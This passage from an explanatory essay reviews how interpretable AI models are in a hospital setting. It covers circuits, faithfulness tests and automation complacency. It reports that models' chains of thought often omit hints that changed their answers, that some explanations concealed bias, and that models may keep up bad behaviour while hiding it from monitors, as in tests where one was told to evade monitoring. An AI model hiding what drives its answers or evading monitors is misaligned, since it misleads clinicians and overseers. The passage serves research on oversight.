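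Some of these circuits are small. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another detects whether it was single or double, and an attention head, the component that carries information between positions, copies the type forward to the end of the string. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They also tested whether the rest of the network was responsible for the behavior. The model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value, and it mostly failed without the circuit.

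Gao and colleagues found that adding total weights to a sparse model, while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, made it both more capable and easier to interpret. That contradicts the simple claim that bigger models are harder to understand. But they haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they concede that sparse models are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

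*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows this up by examining individual weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. The same wasn't true of ordinary, dense models, even Pythia-70m, which is tiny for a language model at about 70 million weights.

### A readable part of a large model

The most recent of these methods comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also at Anthropic. They looked for internal activity that is ready to be put into words. For each layer ℓ of the model they computed

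J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's internal state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′, and E averages this over positions and a thousand prompts. Since the last layer's state determines the next word, J_ℓ links each word in the model's vocabulary to a pattern of activity that makes the word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Researchers can compare the model's activity with these patterns to get a list of matching words.

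The lists often contain intermediate steps that never appear in the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears partway through the model's processing, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

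Typically about 25 of the word patterns are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the method explains. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

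When the researchers suppressed the readable part, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero, and summaries and translations got much worse. But the model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A radiologist would want to know whether a judgement about a shadow on an X-ray depends on the readable part, and no experiment has settled that.

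| Work | Model | What the method accounts for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | A small 18-layer language model | The replacement predicts the same next word or fragment on 50% of selected prompts | Why attention goes where it does |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Most of the mechanisms, even in those cases |
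| Gao and colleagues | Small sparse models of Python code | Three of 20 simple tasks, worked out by hand | Nearly everything else the models do |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% of the variance in internal activity | Most routine processing, and concepts that take more than one vocabulary item |

None of these figures is a share of the model's total behaviour, and they can't be added up or ranked. The 50% in the top row, for instance, comes from prompts that the small model got right with less than 80% confidence, because the researchers wanted to exclude uninteresting ones. Nobody has a figure for how much of a leading model's behaviour people can explain, but it is clearly a small part.

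So the claim that larger models are harder to understand is partly true. They have more parts, and in the one direct comparison, the tools gave a less accurate account of the larger model. But small models aren't understandable either, as the race classifiers and Pythia-70m show. Large language models also have an advantage, because their internal activity relates to words. Gurnee and colleagues' method needs a vocabulary to translate into, which a classifier that outputs a single score for a collapsed lung doesn't have.

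### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people should mostly replace opaque models instead of trying to explain them. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for people to understand or proprietary, so both the race classifiers and Epic's model qualify. She argues that an explanation produced after the fact can't be completely faithful to such a model, because an explanation that matched it in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

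Rudin also argues that people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. She expects such results because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

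This argument is very persuasive for sepsis scores, because Epic's formula was already simple and the company only had to publish it. It is less persuasive for X-rays, where the raw data are pixels and no single pixel means anything. Rudin points to image models that justify a decision by comparing parts of the image with parts of training examples, which a radiologist could at least check by eye. But a neural network makes the comparison, so how it judges two parts to be similar is still inscrutable.

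The advice is hard to follow for a general model, because nobody has built an interpretable model that can write a radiology report, a discharge letter and a summary of a patient's history. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues are probably the closest, and they complete simple Python code. This is a disadvantage of foundation models, but it comes from their range of jobs and free-form output rather than their size. A hospital can ask for a model that its staff can read if it wants a score for one condition, but not if it wants one product to do all 20 jobs.

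### Whether testing can replace understanding

The argument from size also claims that people can't check what they don't understand. Medicine seems to be full of counterexamples, as Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors relied on trials to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they did the same with lithium for bipolar disorder. Plausible theories about mechanisms, on the other hand, have led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that carefully testing a system's accuracy for a particular use matters more than explaining how it works.

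Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's outputs if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from checks that the software does what its designers specified, tests of how it performs under changed conditions, its record of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. They add that a reliable output is not enough to determine what a doctor should do for the patient.

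This seems right but incomplete. The University of Michigan study exposed the sepsis model's failures even though nobody had published the formula. But someone has to do the testing, and hospitals had been using this model for years before independent researchers published a test on this scale.

Tests can also mislead if they share a flaw with the training data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A rule-based model trained on patient records had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but patients could have died if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home. The researchers caught the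 error because they could read the rule. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see.

London could answer that this was a bad test and that a proper trial would have exposed the problem. A trial would have exposed it, but patients would have been harmed in the process.

Understanding how a model works can also help people find failures they wouldn't have thought to test for. Gao and colleagues identified a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and the same method caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. So far such successes involve toy problems, so hospitals today still have to judge a model mostly by how reliably it performs in tests.

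A more serious reply is that a general model has no fixed task to test. Aspirin trials test a drug for a particular condition, and a test of the collapsed-lung classifier works in the same way. If the hospital runs it on 300 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and it catches all of them, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such cases, provided that future patients resemble those in the test. The hospital can test a general model on the same X-rays, but good results there are little evidence that it writes discharge letters well. Each job needs its own test, and staff may start using the model for new jobs at any time.

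The problem already exists in models of health records. *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, discusses models pretrained on millions of patients' records. People use them for "zero-shot" predictions, which are forecasts the models weren't trained to make. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, a model might generate 100 possible futures for the patient, each a sequence of diagnoses, drugs and test results. If 60 of them include a readmission within that time, the model reports a risk of 60%.

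But 60% is only the frequency of readmission in the model's own simulations. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would cut the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about one, but it wouldn't correct an error in the model. If 30% of such patients are actually readmitted, a precise estimate of 60% is still twice the true rate. The only way to check the estimate is to compare it with what happens to actual patients.

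That comparison, which statisticians call calibration, is one of five checks that Stanford HAI recommends. The others are to report performance separately for rare and common events, report how often the model fails to complete a timeline, check whether it relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and test it on quite different groups of patients. None of the five requires understanding the model's weights, so London could accept them all. But a record model can forecast thousands of outcomes, and a good result on readmissions doesn't show that its forecasts of kidney failure are good. Zero-shot prediction is attractive because it needs no preparation for each task, but using it reliably requires much of that preparation anyway.

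Foundation models are also harder to test fairly. A test only works if the model hasn't already seen the answers, and outsiders can't rule that out when the training data is vast and undisclosed. If the model is hosted, they may have only its responses to examine. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in computational biology in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, but it applies to foundation models generally. They think it can make a fair comparison with older methods all but impossible. They also warn that developers who repeatedly submit to the same public test end up fitting their models to it.

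Stahl notes that a system that matches pathologists on well-labelled research data may still do worse in a clinic. A test therefore needs independent data from the hospital's own patients and equipment.

The hospital can test the classifier on a few hundred recent X-rays that the developer has never seen. It should break the results down by race as well as by age and sex, since it can't look inside the model to see whether the model uses race. The result stays valid until the weights, the patients or the scanners change.

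The hospital can test the general model on the X-ray job in much the same way, but it has to settle more details first. It needs a fixed prompt and a fixed version of the model, which the supplier agrees not to change without notice. The supplier also has to promise not to train on the test cases, so that they can still be used to test the next version. Marking takes longer too, because a written report can be wrong in many more ways than a score. For example, a report might correctly mention a collapsed lung but place it on the wrong side.

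If the hospital does all that, it has nearly as much reason to trust the general model on chest X-rays as to trust the classifier, even though the general model may be thousands of times larger. It has no such reason to trust the general model on the other 19 jobs until it tests the model on those too.

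## Explanations that models give of themselves

The hospital's classifier gives the radiologist a score and no reasons. If the radiologist asks the general model why it reported a collapsed lung, it might answer that the edge of the lung is visible and there is only air beyond it. The model generates this explanation the way it generates all its text, by predicting what is likely, and the likely text here is the textbook description of a collapsed lung. The explanation would make the model less opaque if it described how the model reached its finding, but the model could write the same thing whatever had led it there.

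### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the general model reported a collapsed lung because the image shows a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat one. If the model cited the edge of the lung, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Citing the drain would be faithful and much more useful, because it would warn the radiologist that the model may miss untreated patients.

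The unfaithful explanation can still be useful. The radiologist can look for the edge of the lung, and if it is there, it supports the finding however the model reached it. But the explanation doesn't help predict how the model will behave with the next patient.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a person who could do that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights, even though these had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation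 to be completely faithful to a complex model, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. This makes sense, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning can see whether an explanation reads well but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

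### Chain of thought and the hint test

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model uses the words it has already written to compute the next ones. An explanation requested afterwards can't have affected the answer, so there is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful.

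It can still fail in three ways, according to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The prompt may have already settled the answer, so that the reasoning only justifies it. The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words themselves don't reflect that computation. Or the choice and order of the words may carry hidden information. To test for the last two, researchers corrupt or reword the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse. For reasoning that only justifies a settled answer, the standard test is to plant a hint:

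1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

For example, a question might describe a tall young man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and offer four diagnoses. Without a hint, the model correctly chooses B, a collapsed lung. The researchers then add that a professor of medicine believes the answer is D, a heart attack, and the model switches to D. Only the hint changed between the two runs, so it almost certainly caused the switch. The model's reasoning covers the pain and the breathlessness but leaves out the professor, so it is unfaithful. It would have been faithful if it had included deference to the professor as a reason for choosing D. If the model had stayed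 with B or moved to C, the researchers would not have counted the case.

The result is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 100 of 500 answers switch and the reasoning for 40 of those 100 acknowledges the hint, the result is 40%. This doesn't mean that 40% of the model's explanations are faithful, because the test doesn't measure whether the explanations for the other 400 answers are faithful.

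The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

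Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, and was not strongly related to model size.

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful, even though they are much higher than Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. The standard made a large difference when Young scored the cases in two ways. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other began with a search for telltale words. For hints that cited a professor, the first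 method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%. The two methods can disagree when a chain of thought mentions the professor but presents the answer as independently reached.

Users who see only the final answer, such as a radiologist who reads only the finished report, would miss most of what the reasoning discloses. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

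Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on where the hint comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a person's preferences, such as their politics or how much they defer to experts. The cues came either in the user's message or through a tool, as they would if the model looked up a file. Some stated the preference, and others only implied it through emails or a browser history. When answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow it in their reasoning if the cue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when the preference was only implied. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

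This is a concern for the hospital because a general model that retrieves a patient's record takes in much of its information this way. An earlier doctor's guess in the notes might sway the report without appearing in the reasoning. However, the experiment used questions of opinion, so the same percentages may not apply to X-rays.

### Incomplete explanations can still be useful

The hint test may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might make the model give slightly more weight to each symptom that fits a heart attack. The stated reasons would then have produced the answer, so the reasoning would be incomplete but not made up. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes this kind of gradual, mostly unstated bias as one of several ways a hint could work.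 The paper proposes rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning to see where the answer begins to shift, which would help tell these possibilities apart.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests based on tricking a model become less informative as models get harder to trick. They instead ask whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model gives different heart disease assessments for two patients who differ only in age. A faithful explanation of the first assessment should mention age, which should help a reader predict the second.

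In the experiment, five other language models made the predictions, both with and without the explanation. The score is

(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 9/30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also beat those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. So the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't supply.

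Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

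That case suggests a hidden bias, and *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) also found explanations that concealed the influence of social bias. On medical questions, it found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. But bias doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education made misleading explanations more common, but changes in sex or race did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly failed to describe how they used the factors that mattered most to the task.

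Evidence is mixed on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could make a small edit to an input that would change their own answer. Larger models did this much more reliably, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found that very small models explain themselves worst, but saw no clear trend among commercial models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests are proxies based on different assumptions, so their results can differ. None of these results suggests that larger models generally give less faithful explanations.

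### Monitorability

A chain of thought is monitorable if a person or another program can use it to catch unwanted behaviour, even if the reasoning is incomplete. Suppose the general model sometimes copies the patient's last report instead of reading the new X-ray. If its reasoning mentions the copying, a monitor can stop the new report.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for detecting a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be readable and faithful, the monitor must detect the behaviour, and reading the reasoning must catch more than watching the model's actions alone. Training can break these conditions. If developers penalise a model for writing about bad behaviour, it may stop writing about the behaviour but continue it.

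OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also disclosed growing difficulties with monitoring. They found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that their methods differ too much for outsiders to compare the results.

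A hospital therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will explain itself better than the last. It may not be able to check, because developers have commercial and safety reasons to keep a model's raw reasoning private.

### Whether models can report their internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested more directly whether a model has any access to what happens inside it. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when it was asked to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before using the word,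 and then name the concept correctly.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. They never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. Lindsey warns that the models added details about what the injection felt like, which nobody can verify and which the models may have made up.

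Later work qualifies these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 injected concepts and found that a model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open-weight models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. They may have detected only that something was unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports some evidence that models also detect the content, but acknowledges that a general signal of abnormality could explain the yes-or-no answers.

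Even perfect scores on this task would not settle the radiologist's question, because noticing one planted concept is much simpler than reporting which features of an X-ray led to a diagnosis and how they combined.

### Heat maps on smaller models

Image classifiers can't explain their scores in words, but their makers often supply a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the score. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A heat map that highlights the edge of the lung looks like good evidence that the classifier is working.

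In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one, they replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a model has learned should change substantially in both tests.

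The simple pixel maps and the GradCAM maps changed. But maps from two other methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same when the weights were random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and uses neither a model nor training data. Outlines usually coincide with the object in the picture, so the maps looked right. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a map for a CT scan. If the map stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

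*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of the checks depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed the check. That weakens the case against the method, but its maps still aren't safe to accept without further evidence because, as the paper concedes, researchers generally don't know what the correct map would look like.

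### An old risk in a more convincing form

Unfaithful explanation is not a new risk, since a classifier's heat map can also misrepresent how the classifier reached its output. The risk in verbal explanations also predates today's chatbots. Researchers had already attached text generators to models and trained the generators on explanations that people had written. Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that nothing guaranteed such explanations were faithful.

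Foundation models probably amplify the risk, because of their free-form output rather than their size. A heat map can only mark a place, and if it marks the chest drain, the radiologist can see that something is wrong. A written explanation gives reasons in the radiologist's own terms and need not mention the drain, and the model can extend it through any number of follow-up questions. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) adds that designers of earlier, narrower robots could limit the possible explanations in advance. It calls the explanations that foundation models produce after the fact "performative rationalisations", though it offers an argument rather than measurements.

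IBM's *Unexplainable output risk for AI* also warns that wrong explanations might lead to over-trust. But the image models in its example, which predicted patients' race, gave no explanations, so the example doesn't show that fluent explanations are worse. How much worse they are depends on how users respond to them, which is a separate question from whether they are faithful.

On average, a model's explanations of itself make it somewhat less opaque, because they help people predict what it will do. But in a particular case an explanation may hide the real cause, and the radiologist can't tell from the text whether it has. The hospital could at least measure the problem with its own version of the hint test, by sending the model the same X-rays twice, once with a referral note that suggests a collapsed lung and once with a neutral note. Radiologists use referral notes too, so a changed report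 isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the finding changes and the explanation cites only the image, the radiologist is getting the referring doctor's guess back as if it were independent evidence.

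## Automation complacency and how it has been measured

Both of the hospital's products rely on the radiologist to catch their mistakes. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, given its error rate and the stakes. Researchers studied it in aircraft and industrial plants long before foundation models existed, though they haven't always agreed on what to call it.

### One missed lung, five terms

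Suppose a radiologist used to spend a minute on each chest X-ray. She now works with a classifier that flags abnormal images, and because it has been right almost every time for months, she spends only ten seconds on any image it hasn't flagged. One morning it misses a small collapsed lung, and she signs the X-ray off as normal.

If a ten-second glance is too short for what is at stake, she is complacent, and she was already complacent in the months before the missed lung, when her glances did no harm.

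Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave none. The radiologist showed this bias when she passed the X-ray because the classifier hadn't flagged it. She would still have shown automation bias, but not complacency, if she had studied the image carefully, noticed a faint line at the edge of the lung, and assumed the classifier was right.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, whatever the psychological cause, so a hospital can count cases of it without knowing what the radiologist was thinking. If a radiologist accepted an AI's wrong reading of a lung X-ray because her manager had given her 200 X-rays to read before noon, that would still count as over-reliance, but it would be odd to call her complacent.

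Trust is an attitude, in this case how strongly a radiologist believes the classifier will be right. It usually affects how much people check, but a radiologist who distrusts the classifier may still skip checks because the queue is long, and one who trusts it may still check every image because the hospital requires it.

A radiologist's loss of skill shows when she works without the classifier. If she then misses a collapsed lung that she would have spotted five years ago, she may be out of practice, since there was no advice to mislead her.

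Other writers distinguish complacency from automation bias differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, so they would class the missed lung as complacency. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a health care paper called *Automation complacency*, say that complacency arises when someone wrongly assumes a system is running smoothly and fails to allow for problems, which makes it partly a mistaken belief. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check what the researchers counted as well as what they called it.

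### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people would find it hard to check machines. She was mainly concerned with industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong, when a human operator had to step in. The designers of these plants often regarded operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. But the operators were still left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which were an arbitrary and often difficult set.

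One of these tasks was to watch for faults. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants had operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

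Operators also had to judge a system that did the job better than they could. If a computer weighs more information than a person can and applies more exact criteria, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A radiologist is in this position if the hospital bought the classifier because it finds collapsed lungs that radiologists overlook.

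Janhonen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in today's hospitals. Suppliers sell algorithms as decision support for clinicians, but if nobody could assess the algorithm's reasons in the time available, the algorithm is in effect making the decision. The clinician can still contribute knowledge that the algorithm lacks. In one example, an algorithm clears a patient to go home and have physiotherapy there, although the patient walks poorly even on flat ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance. A clinician who knows about the stairs can catch that error without understanding the algorithm.

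Bainbridge also worried that operators who only monitor a process get out of practice, yet have to take over when it is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. She thought the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have this experience. The most successful systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely practise running the process by hand.

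She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But when a classifier misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist sees an image with no flag, just as they would for a healthy patient.

### Steady automation and divided attention

*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants noticed.

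For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. Since the constant routine caught only a low share of malfunctions for some participants, steadiness seems to matter as well as accuracy.

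The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do but monitor the system. They then noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The effect in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do at the same time, so Bainbridge's point about vigilance can't be the whole explanation, at least within half an hour.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

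The radiologist, for example, has X-rays to read, a phone that rings and a colleague with a question. She finds out at once if she neglects the phone, but when she doesn't check the classifier, nearly always nothing happens, because it was right. Each time a check finds nothing wrong, she has some reason to spend that time elsewhere, so she gradually checks less. She then notices fewer of the classifier's mistakes, which makes it seem more reliable than it is, and she checks even less.

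A person can become complacent without being lazy or deciding to stop checking. Janhonen and colleagues, who draw on the theory, describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and say that experts are no better protected from it than beginners. The theory also suggests that complacency and automation bias often occur together because a person who has stopped looking at the other evidence has only the system's advice to go on.

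### Errors that only an aid can cause

People also miss faults without automation, so a missed fault doesn't show that the automation contributed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared people who had a computer aid with people who did the same task without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design and results in detail.

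Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always right.

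| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students made a commission error by following it about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% made all six.

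Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, because the aid was right on 88 events and helped a good deal on those. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. On these figures, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on about 20 events instead of 12, assuming the students didn't become more careful as a result.

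Misplaced trust doesn't explain the errors well, because the students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. However, students who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested four remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen, and telling students in training that they must check the aid against the gauges made no significant difference to either kind of error. Only teaching students about omission and commission errors beforehand helped. Those students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed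 just as many unannounced events.

The result for pairs matters to the hospital because it relies partly on a second reading to catch abnormalities missed in the first. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment doesn't show that second readers are useless. But a second radiologist who is just as busy, and who sees the same unflagged image, may add less protection than the hospital expects.

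### When the system improves and checking declines

Suppose a hospital uses a system that makes 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs, and the staff who check it catch 80% of them. Twenty errors get through. The hospital then replaces it with a system that makes only 20 errors in 1,000. Staff find that the new system is nearly always right and check it less, so they catch only 30% of its errors, and 14 get through.

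The system's errors have fallen by four-fifths, but the errors that reach patients have fallen by less than a third. If staff still caught 80% of errors, only four would have reached patients instead of 14, so the decline in checking accounts for the other ten.

The hospital is still better off than before, and in this example it would be no worse off even if staff stopped checking, because the new system makes only as many errors as staff used to miss. But a decline in checking can cancel out a smaller improvement, as in the earlier example where staff missed 45% of the general model's errors instead of 30%. Improving a system is certain to reduce harm only if it now makes fewer errors than the people checking it used to miss.

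The same figures show why people don't keep checking. With the old system, staff caught 80 errors in 1,000 outputs, or about one in every 12 or 13. With the new one, they catch six, or about one in every 167. They could check outputs all morning without finding anything, and Bainbridge thought people could not do that kind of work well for long.

All these numbers are invented. How far checking falls when a system improves has to be measured, and it may differ between jobs.

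### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether automation bias also affects radiologists reading breast X-rays, who have real patients and more experience than students in a flight simulator. Radiologists rate how suspicious these images look on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each radiologist saw a rating presented as an AI system's suggestion, then gave their own.

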